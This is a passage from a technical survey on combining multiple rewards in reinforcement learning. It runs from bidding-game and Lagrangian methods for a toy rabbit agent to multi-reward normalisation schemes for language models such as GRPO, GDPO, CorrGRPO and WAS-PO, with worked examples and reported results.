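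If a second policy had a threshold of 0.5 in X, the two thresholds would add up to 0.75, and the designer could guarantee both objectives with budgets of, say, 0.35 and 0.65, without needing an exchange rate between the goals. If the thresholds add up to more than 1, the designer can't guarantee both and has to decide which goal gets the guarantee when dividing the budget.

Avoiding the wolf is difficult to guarantee in this way. Suppose the wolf stands still and the rabbit can walk from any cell to any other. A hostile policy that tries to lead the rabbit to the wolf can then still succeed from every cell, so none of its thresholds is 1. The averaging rule therefore makes all of them 0, which means that the policy can eventually succeed with any budget above 0. FindFood isn't hostile, and the method has versions in which each policy may assume that the other pursues its own objective. But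 the guarantee then depends on what kind of module the other one is, which a module's author doesn't know when working independently.

The method also works only for goals with a clear point of success, so it can't express "as many meals as possible" unless someone chooses a number of meals that counts as enough. The original version handled only two objectives, but *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) extends the theory to several bidders, which makes it possible to combine more than two policies.

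### Limits instead of weights

A designer may find it easier to say how many wolf encounters are acceptable than how many meals one encounter is worth. The agent then maximises food subject to a limit. The usual method for this turns the limit back into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and lets training find its size. If $J_F$ is the expected number of meals, $J_W$ the expected number of wolf encounters and $d$ the limit, the agent maximises

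$$J_F - \lambda\,(J_W - d)$$

and after each round of training the program adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_W - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. While the agent exceeds the limit, encounters become more expensive, and while it stays below the limit they become cheaper. At any moment the agent is still maximising a weighted sum. Suppose the rabbit has three policies, with these averages per 1,000 steps:

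| Policy | Meals | Encounters | Meals − λ × encounters, λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 4 | **10** | 2 | −22 |
| Careful | 7 | 1 | 7 | **5** | −1 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With a limit of one encounter, the rabbit starts at $\lambda = 0$ with the bold policy, which has three encounters too many. If $\eta = 0.5$, the multiplier rises to 1.5. The careful policy is now best and meets the limit exactly, so the multiplier stays there. Any multiplier between 1 and 7 would have the same result.

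If AvoidWolf's author had counted ten points for each encounter and set the limit at ten points, the suitable multipliers would lie between 0.1 and 0.7. Given a suitable step size, training would adjust the multiplier to the new scale, and the rabbit would end up with the same policy. The author can therefore state the limit in the module's own unit without knowing anything about FindFood, which is an advantage when modules are written independently.

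With a limit of two encounters, no single weight is enough. The multiplier moves back and forth around 1, where the bold and careful policies are equally good. It rises by $2\eta$ after each bold round and falls by $\eta$ after each careful one, so the rabbit is bold a third of the time. On average the rabbit meets the wolf twice and eats eight meals, which is the best possible within the limit. But training may stop on either policy, so the designer has to keep the mixture and not just the last policy.

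The limit now sets the trade-off, which has drawbacks. Once the limit is met, the agent gains nothing from being safer. If one policy gives 10 meals and one encounter while another gives 9.9 meals and none, a rabbit with a limit of one encounter chooses the first. In a more dangerous world, there may be no policy that meets the limit, and the multiplier then keeps growing until food hardly matters. Several authors can also each set a reasonable limit and find that no agent can satisfy all of them together. Someone also has to decide which component to maximise.

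Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then maximised helpfulness with a limit on the average cost. Comparisons between answers don't fix the zero point that a limit needs, so they also had judges label each answer as harmful or harmless, and trained the cost model to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They compared adjusting the weight during training with using several fixed weights. Extreme fixed weights sacrificed one quality to the other, and adjusting the weight gave a better balance.

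A limit on the average lets very harmless answers offset harmful ones. A model that meets the limit on a training sample may also exceed it on other data. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this second problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train with a stricter limit than the real one, then test the finished model statistically, so that the chance of accepting a model that breaks the real limit stays below a level the user chooses. They tested this method on three small language models. The guarantee applies to the learned cost, so it can be no better than the cost model.

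### Strict priorities

A strict priority needs neither a weight nor a limit. The agent keeps only the actions that are best for AvoidWolf, and FindFood chooses among those. Changing the scale of either module has no effect, but FindFood matters only when several actions tie for best under AvoidWolf. In the rabbit's table, west is worth 0.3 to AvoidWolf and north 0.2, so the rabbit goes west, although north would be far better for food. Learned values are almost never exactly equal, so in practice FindFood would almost never affect the choice.

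The common remedy is to allow some slack. If FindFood may choose among all actions within 0.15 of AvoidWolf's best, the rabbit goes north. But the slack is measured in units of AvoidWolf's reward. If AvoidWolf's author had made every reward ten times as large, north would be one point worse than west, and a slack of 0.15 would exclude it. If the module outputs probabilities, the designer could instead state the slack as, for example, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the wolf, which amounts to setting a limit on risk for each decision.

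### Rewards as evidence about one goal

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) treats separately written rewards as evidence about a single reward that the designer has in mind, rather than as goals to be balanced. Writing one reward that works in many environments is hard, so the designer writes a separate one for each environment, and the method infers the common reward from them.

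The inference rests on a model of how people write rewards. If the intended reward is $w$, a designer working on environment $M_i$ is more likely to write a reward $\tilde w_i$ if the behaviour it produces there, $\xi_i$, is good according to $w$:

$$P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, R_w(\xi_i)\big)$$

Here $R_w(\xi_i)$ is the return of that behaviour under the intended reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer succeeds. Bayes' rule then combines the evidence from all the environments:

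$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_n) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_i P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Suppose the intended reward is the number of meals minus $k$ for each wolf encounter, and that $k$ is 1, 5 or 20 with equal probability. In the first environment, the rabbit can get three meals with one encounter or one meal with none, and the designer's reward makes it take the safe option. In the second, it can get 12 meals with one encounter or two meals with none, and the designer's reward makes it take the risk. If $\beta = 1$ and equally many of the possible rewards lead to each option, the evidence is as follows:

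| $k$ | Probability of the safe choice in the first environment | Probability of the risky choice in the second | Probability of $k$ given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.9999 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |

The two written rewards may use different units, because only the behaviour they produce counts as evidence. The relative weight of food and danger comes from the choices the designer made where the two conflicted.

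The method can help estimate the exchange rate only if at least one environment contains both food and a wolf, and has a reward that handles both. If FindFood's author worked in a world without a wolf, every $k$ predicts the author's reward equally well, so that reward provides no evidence about the exchange rate. The same is true of AvoidWolf if its author worked in a world without food.

Ratner and colleagues had people write rewards for a grid world and for the movements of a seven-joint robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment was faster and easier than writing one reward for all of them, and the result was better. The advantage was greatest when each environment involved only some of the features that mattered. In these studies the same person wrote all the rewards for a task, so the rewards all reflected one intended goal.

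### When the sources conflict

Multiplying the evidence can go badly wrong if one of the sources is mistaken or if the sources have different goals. Suppose the first source gives probabilities of 79.9%, 20% and 0.1% to $k$ = 1, 5 and 20, and the second gives the same numbers in reverse order. Multiplying them and rescaling gives $k = 5$ a probability of 96%, so the agent is almost certain of a value to which each source gave only 20%.

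*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that an agent given two conflicting rewards should become less certain about the intended reward, and keep a broad range of possibilities that includes trade-offs between the two. Its method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce in various proportions and infers a reward that would explain each mixture. In a toy environment, the method balanced caution well against using what the sources agree on. A broad distribution makes the agent cautious, but it doesn't settle which source is right. If the people who wrote the two rewards value food and safety differently, there is no single intended reward to find.

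Even a correct distribution doesn't remove the need for a common scale, because the agent still has to act on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the agent maximises the expected reward, which is the sum of the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities. In the table above, the average of $k$ is about 4.1, so the agent treats one encounter as being as bad as 4.1 meals are good. But with the same evidence and probabilities, the candidates could equally be written with the encounter as the unit, so that each encounter has a reward of $-1$ and each meal a reward of $1/k$. The average value of a meal is then about 0.38 encounters, and one encounter is only as bad as 2.7 meals are good.

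## Summed rewards in the training of language models

Developers who want a language model to be correct, well formatted, brief and safe usually write one reward for each quality and add the rewards up. A single team normally writes all of them, so it can put them on a common scale. But training algorithms rescale the rewards before using them to update the model, and some change the relative weights that the team chose.

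### From a sum to a learning signal

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the rewards usually arrive only when the answer is complete. Simple rules can compute many of them. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 1 if it has the required format, so the total is 0, 1 or 2. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes a model that writes reports on CT scans, gives the rewards explicit weights:

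$$R = 2.0\,r_{\text{set}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{struct}} + r_{\text{len}}$$

Here $r_{\text{set}}$ scores the list of abnormalities, $r_{\text{struct}}$ scores the organisation of the report between 0 and 1, and $r_{\text{len}}$ is a penalty of at most 1 for a report that is too short or too long. If $r_{\text{set}}$ also runs from 0 to 1, a bad length can subtract half as much from the total reward as a perfect list of findings adds.

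Other sums have many more terms. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists 34 scores and penalties for a model that transcribes pages. The developers left out a separate penalty for short outputs because, with such a penalty, an empty output can score higher than half a page of text.

Even a small extra reward can involve a trade-off. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the model's text more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

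A widely used algorithm for learning from such totals is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. A program scores each answer on every reward and adds the scores.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the totals spread.
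4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive result more likely and those of answers with a negative result less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

The result of the third step is called the advantage. If $R_j$ is the total for answer $j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of training a value function. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. Since this division applies to the total reward, it preserves the relative weights the developers chose for correctness and format, but it changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt.

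### Two answers and two rewards

In *GDPO*, an NVIDIA preprint, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by the standard deviation discards useful information. Their example has two answers, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same and an answer that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal.

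Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is answer $j$'s score on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward. A reward on which all answers score the same contributes nothing. The program then rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that the numbers don't grow as developers add rewards. Before this last step, the advantages in the example are:

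| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

GDPO separates the case of 0 and 2 from the other two, but it still gives the same advantages for 0 and 1 as for 1 and 2. Leaving out the division would separate the cases equally well in this small example. Liu and colleagues show that GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than either alternative when there are more answers or more rewards.

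One of their examples doesn't work, however. Two of its three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so each has a total of 1. They state that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are zero, because the normalised values of the two rewards are exact negatives of each other and cancel.

### Normalising also sets weights

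More distinct advantages only help if the distinctions match what the developers want. Suppose that correctness and format have equal weight and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Correct | Well formatted | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO gives the most credit to the wrong answer because it is the only well-formatted answer in the group, whereas two answers are correct. Format therefore counts for more than correctness on this prompt, although nobody chose that weighting.

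The effect is larger in bigger groups. If only one of 16 answers earns a yes-or-no reward, its normalised score is 3.75. If half of them earn it, each successful answer gets 0.97. In the preprint *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), a proof shows what this does to the goal of training. When the normalising statistics are treated as fixed, GDPO follows a weighted sum in which reward $k$ has the weight

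$$\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

on prompt $x$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of that reward among the answers to the prompt. For the lone success, this multiplies the chosen weight by 4. For the reward that half the answers earn, it multiplies the weight by about 1.9. The exchange rate between two rewards therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and it shifts during training as the model improves. This is the fault of scaling modules in each state separately, transferred to prompts.

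Yes-or-no rewards limit the problem in small groups. With four answers, their standard deviation can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.58. The standard deviation of a continuous reward can be arbitrarily close to zero. If four answers have length rewards of 0.61, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.76, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so GDPO multiplies the weight on length by more than 15. Differences that hardly matter can then influence training as much as whether an answer is correct.

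### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three kinds of task. In tool calling, a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. They trained two small models on about 4,000 examples with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, and averaged the results over five runs. For mathematics, they used about 40,000 competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the tool-calling results and those for AIME, one of the five mathematics tests:

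| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
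| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered five mathematics tests and three models. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On AIME, training with either method made every model less accurate in exchange for much shorter answers.

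On the tool-calling task, the researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The 1.5B model reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its answers had the correct format. Leaving out the division therefore isn't a reliable substitute for GDPO, even though it separates the same cases in the two-answer example.

For programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points above GRPO's on four benchmarks, and the two methods had about the same share of overlong answers. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, their pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

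Other groups have found smaller differences. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a coding model on a sum of seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, found that with two models, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.0 and 0.6 points on writing database queries, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 on following instructions, less than the spread between runs. Both papers are preprints that propose a competing method, so their authors had no reason to favour GDPO. The results suggest that normalising each reward before summing often helps a little, and that how much it helps depends on the task.

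### An easy reward beside a hard one

With both GRPO and GDPO, the models in the mathematics experiments learned within about 100 training steps to keep their answers short, while their correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long. The model's answers on AIME became clearly longer only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers conclude that a model often optimizes the easier reward unless the weights differ greatly.

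Part of this behaviour is optimal under the summed reward. Suppose that on a hard problem, long answers are correct 20% of the time and never earn the length reward, while short answers are correct 5% of the time and always earn it. With equal weights, a long answer earns 0.20 on average and a short one 1.05. The short answer remains better until the weight on length falls below 0.15. A developer who thinks of 0.5 as a low weight may still be rewarding brevity far too much.

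The remedy is to pay the length reward only when the answer is also correct. In the example, a short answer then earns 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 on average, so the long answer is better even with equal weights. For DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, this change had the following effect:

| Method | Length reward | Accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
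| GDPO | Always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the model was more accurate than before training (55.4%), and far fewer of its answers were too long. Changing the weight also affected length more predictably than it had without GDPO.

If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $\ell$ is 1 for a short one, the new total is $c + c\,\ell$, which is no longer a sum of one reward for correctness and one for length. A short, correct answer earns 2 and an answer with neither quality earns 0, while correctness alone earns 1 and brevity alone earns 0. The goal therefore fails the test of additive independence in the same way as the key and the map. Whoever writes the length reward has to know how the program checks correctness, so independent authors could not have written the two parts.

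*R3S* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, uses a stricter gate. An answer that has the right format, stays in the target language and does not repeat itself gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. Any other answer gets 0. This gate applies to each answer separately, whereas the constrained training described earlier limits an average. The reward of 0.1 gives the model something to learn from when it cannot solve a problem.

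### When one reward drowns out another

If developers add rewards in their original units, the one that varies most has the most influence on the total. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues measured this directly in *Two is better than one*, a preprint from May 2026. They trained models on mathematics problems without using the correct solutions. One reward was the share, between 0 and 1, of sampled answers that reached the same conclusion. The other was the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote, and the size of this reward depends on how many tokens the model can choose from. Both had a weight of 0.5.

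Adding the two rewards before normalising them made the confidence reward's contribution to the gradient, which determines how training changes the model, 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. Normalising each reward first brought the two contributions to the same order of magnitude. The confidence reward's dominance was risky because training on confidence alone led the models to write short, repetitive texts that never reached an answer. After 280 steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 67.2% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K with separate normalisation and 46.5% without it.

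Here the formula gave the confidence reward an arbitrary unit, so equal weights had no clear meaning before normalisation. The case for GDPO is strongest in this situation. Hu, Jin and colleagues (*LightningRL*, ICML 2026) had a similar problem when they rewarded a model for both accuracy and the number of tokens it could write at once. They found that one reward could dominate the raw sum, and they also normalised each reward separately. In the NV-Reason-CT formula, by contrast, the developers chose the factors of 2.0 and 0.5 on purpose, and normalising each reward by its own spread would partly undo that choice.

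CorrGRPO leaves the sum alone and changes only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} \sigma_k\,\sigma_l\,\rho_{kl}$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$. When rewards rise and fall together, the variance is larger and every advantage in the group is smaller. But a reward in large units can determine the result almost alone. In an example with four answers and three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of the variance, so the strong correlation between the other two has little effect. CorrGRPO replaces the variances and covariances with correlations, which have no units.

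This changes how much the model learns from a prompt but not which answers it prefers for that prompt. The exchange rates stay as the developers wrote them. The units still matter somewhat, because doubling every reward doubles every advantage, which isn't the case in GRPO. In the coding experiments, CorrGRPO had the highest average score for all four model sizes. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO, 47.3% with GRPO and 47.6% before training.

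### Rewards that have little left to teach

Some rewards stop being useful early in training. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) point out in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* that a format reward can quickly reach its ceiling and then make up most of the total. In both GRPO and GDPO, a reward has no effect on a prompt where every answer earns it. But while a few answers still fail to earn it, normalising magnifies those failures.

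Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a preprint from August, lower a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest, the new weight is

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment and is not a discount factor. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as GDPO. Suppose the format reward averages 0.95 and the correctness reward 0.40, with equal original weights. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights become 0.05 and 0.60, so correctness counts twelve times as much as format.

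The adjustment can make training discourage an answer that GDPO would encourage. An answer with normalised scores of 1.0 for format and −0.5 for correctness has a positive sum under GDPO, but in this example the adjustment makes the sum negative for any $\gamma$ above about 0.28.

In mathematics, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with gains of up to 5% on AIME. On programming tasks, it raised the pass rate by up to 2.3%. The main mathematics results come from one training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

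The method assumes that the distance to the maximum shows how much the model can still improve. If the best achievable average is 0.6, for instance because some labels are wrong, the reward keeps at least 40% of its weight throughout training when $\gamma = 1$. The method also doesn't prevent the model from getting worse at a goal it had already mastered. A high average is also a poor reason to give a safety reward a low weight. If 99% of answers are safe, the safety reward keeps only 1% of its original weight, although the remaining failures may be the ones that matter most.

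### Crediting the right tokens

All these methods give every token of an answer the same advantage. A database query with one wrong column name can therefore get a penalty on all its tokens, including those that format it correctly. If the other rewards outweigh the penalty, training makes the wrong column name more likely.

Zhai and colleagues try to give each reward's credit to the tokens that earned it. After the model has written an answer, a program computes how likely the model would have been to write each possible next token if it had known what the checks look for, such as the reference query or the error message. It then repeats the calculation without the information that belongs to one reward. If the predictions at some token differ a lot, that token is relevant to the reward. With $q_{k,t}$ as the difference at token $t$ and $\bar q_k$ as the average over the answer, reward $k$'s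 advantage at that token is multiplied by

$$(1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

$\beta$ is the share of the advantage that is distributed among tokens according to relevance. If an answer has four tokens and only the last is relevant, $\beta = 0.5$ gives factors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. These average 1, so the reward's total credit for the answer stays the same.

The results on database queries and instructions were:

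| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | Credit by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Following instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

These gains are modest but consistent. The method assigns credit within an answer but does not determine how much weight format should have relative to correctness. The program still normalises each reward and adds the results, now separately for every token. The method also requires a description of what each check looks for, which a developer can easily write for a rule but not for a neural network that scores answers.

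### Counting the same success twice

Many rewards overlap. In the coding reward that Hu, Jing and colleagues used, a program that passes all tests must also run, compile and have valid syntax, and each of these earns separate points. When the page-transcribing model's output is too long, it gets a length penalty and also scores lower for content.

Olaleye and colleagues study what such overlaps do to the weights, in a preprint from November. Suppose that two normalised rewards have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of the weighted sum with each reward, which measures how closely the two move together, is

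$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1$$

The second reward has half the weight of the first, but the sum follows it almost as closely.

Whether correlation between the rewards needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If they apply to the rewards as written, the sum is right even when the rewards are correlated. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge this but adopt another reading, in which a weight should apply only to what a reward measures separately from the others. Their method, WAS-PO, whitens the normalised rewards, which removes the correlations between them, and then applies the weights.

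The drawback is that a reward can end up with a negative weight. For two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$, whitening reverses the less important one exactly when their correlation is above

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

With initial weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the second weight negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the two normalised rewards become 2.94 and −2.01. Whitening magnifies the small difference between two almost identical rewards. Here, that difference is between correct answers with and without the right format, and the method gives more credit to correct answers without the right format.

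This happened in an experiment on GSM8K. The format reward was given only for correct answers, as Liu and colleagues recommend, so it was almost a copy of the correctness reward. With WAS-PO, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training while accuracy kept rising. With GDPO, both rose. Giving an easy reward only when the model also gets a hard one therefore solves one problem but creates the kind of correlation that makes whitening dangerous.

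On tool calling with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results were mixed:

| Rewards | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Reward during training | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | Accuracy on new examples | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | Reward during training | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| | Accuracy on new examples | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | Reward during training | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
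| | Accuracy on new examples | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The results with two and three rewards are averages over seven runs. The researchers did only three runs with four rewards, and recorded accuracy on new examples for two of them. WAS-PO earned the most reward during training with three and four rewards, but this didn't make the model more accurate on new examples. GRPO matched or slightly exceeded GDPO's accuracy with two and four rewards, which is further evidence against a general advantage for GDPO.

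WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of over the answers to one prompt, and only the test with two rewards separated the effect of this change from that of whitening. The researchers don't recommend the method for improving accuracy, and they advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing.

### Adding the scores of reward models

Rules can check a format or a test result, but for qualities such as helpfulness developers often use reward models trained on people's comparisons. Adding their raw scores lets an excellent result on one quality hide a poor result on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a remedy in their 2024 paper on transforming rewards. They subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and pass the difference through a logarithm and the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model:

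$$u_i = \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Under that model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a judge prefers the answer to the reference on quality $i$. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different qualities are independent, the product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on all of them, so the sum behaves like a logical "and".

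The two answers from the earlier example, which tied when their raw scores were added, now differ:

| Scores relative to the references | Raw sum | Transformed sum | Probability of beating both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 2.2 | 4.4 | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| 4.6 and −0.2 | 4.4 | −0.81 | 0.45 |

If the judgements are not independent, the probabilities change, but the first answer still ranks higher here. It beats both references at least 80% of the time, and the second does so at most 45% of the time, however the judgements are related.

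The transformation also gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 4.6 to 5.6 adds less than 0.01 to the transformed sum, while raising one from −0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.43. A model therefore gains little from raising an already high score, where it would be most likely to exploit errors in a reward model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the transformed sum to train models to be helpful and harmless, and reported substantial improvements over adding raw scores.

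This is a Nash product whose utilities are the probabilities of beating the reference answers. Someone has to choose these answers, because they supply the zero point that the product otherwise lacks. Choosing a very good reference for safety and a mediocre one for helpfulness makes the combined reward stricter about safety. The scale of the scores also matters. If one reward model's scores were twice as large for the same differences in quality, a 90% chance of beating the reference would become almost 99%.

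GDPO's normalisation doesn't replace this transformation. Each of the two answers in the table is ahead on one quality and behind on the other, so if they form a group, their normalised scores of 0.71 and −0.71 cancel and the answers tie again. Zhu, Su and Liu separately normalise the rewards in a sum that includes a grading model's score, a measure of similarity in meaning, and rules for accuracy, format and length. This puts the scores on a similar scale within each group, but a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another.

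Combining more reward models doesn't necessarily provide more independent evidence. Olaleye and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models trained on similar data made the same errors. If two such models both overrate long answers, adding their scores counts the error twice. Whitening could remove some of the overlap, but it could also reverse one model's effect on the total if the two models' scores were correlated strongly enough. Olaleye and colleagues didn't test whether reward models trained on overlapping data are correlated that strongly.
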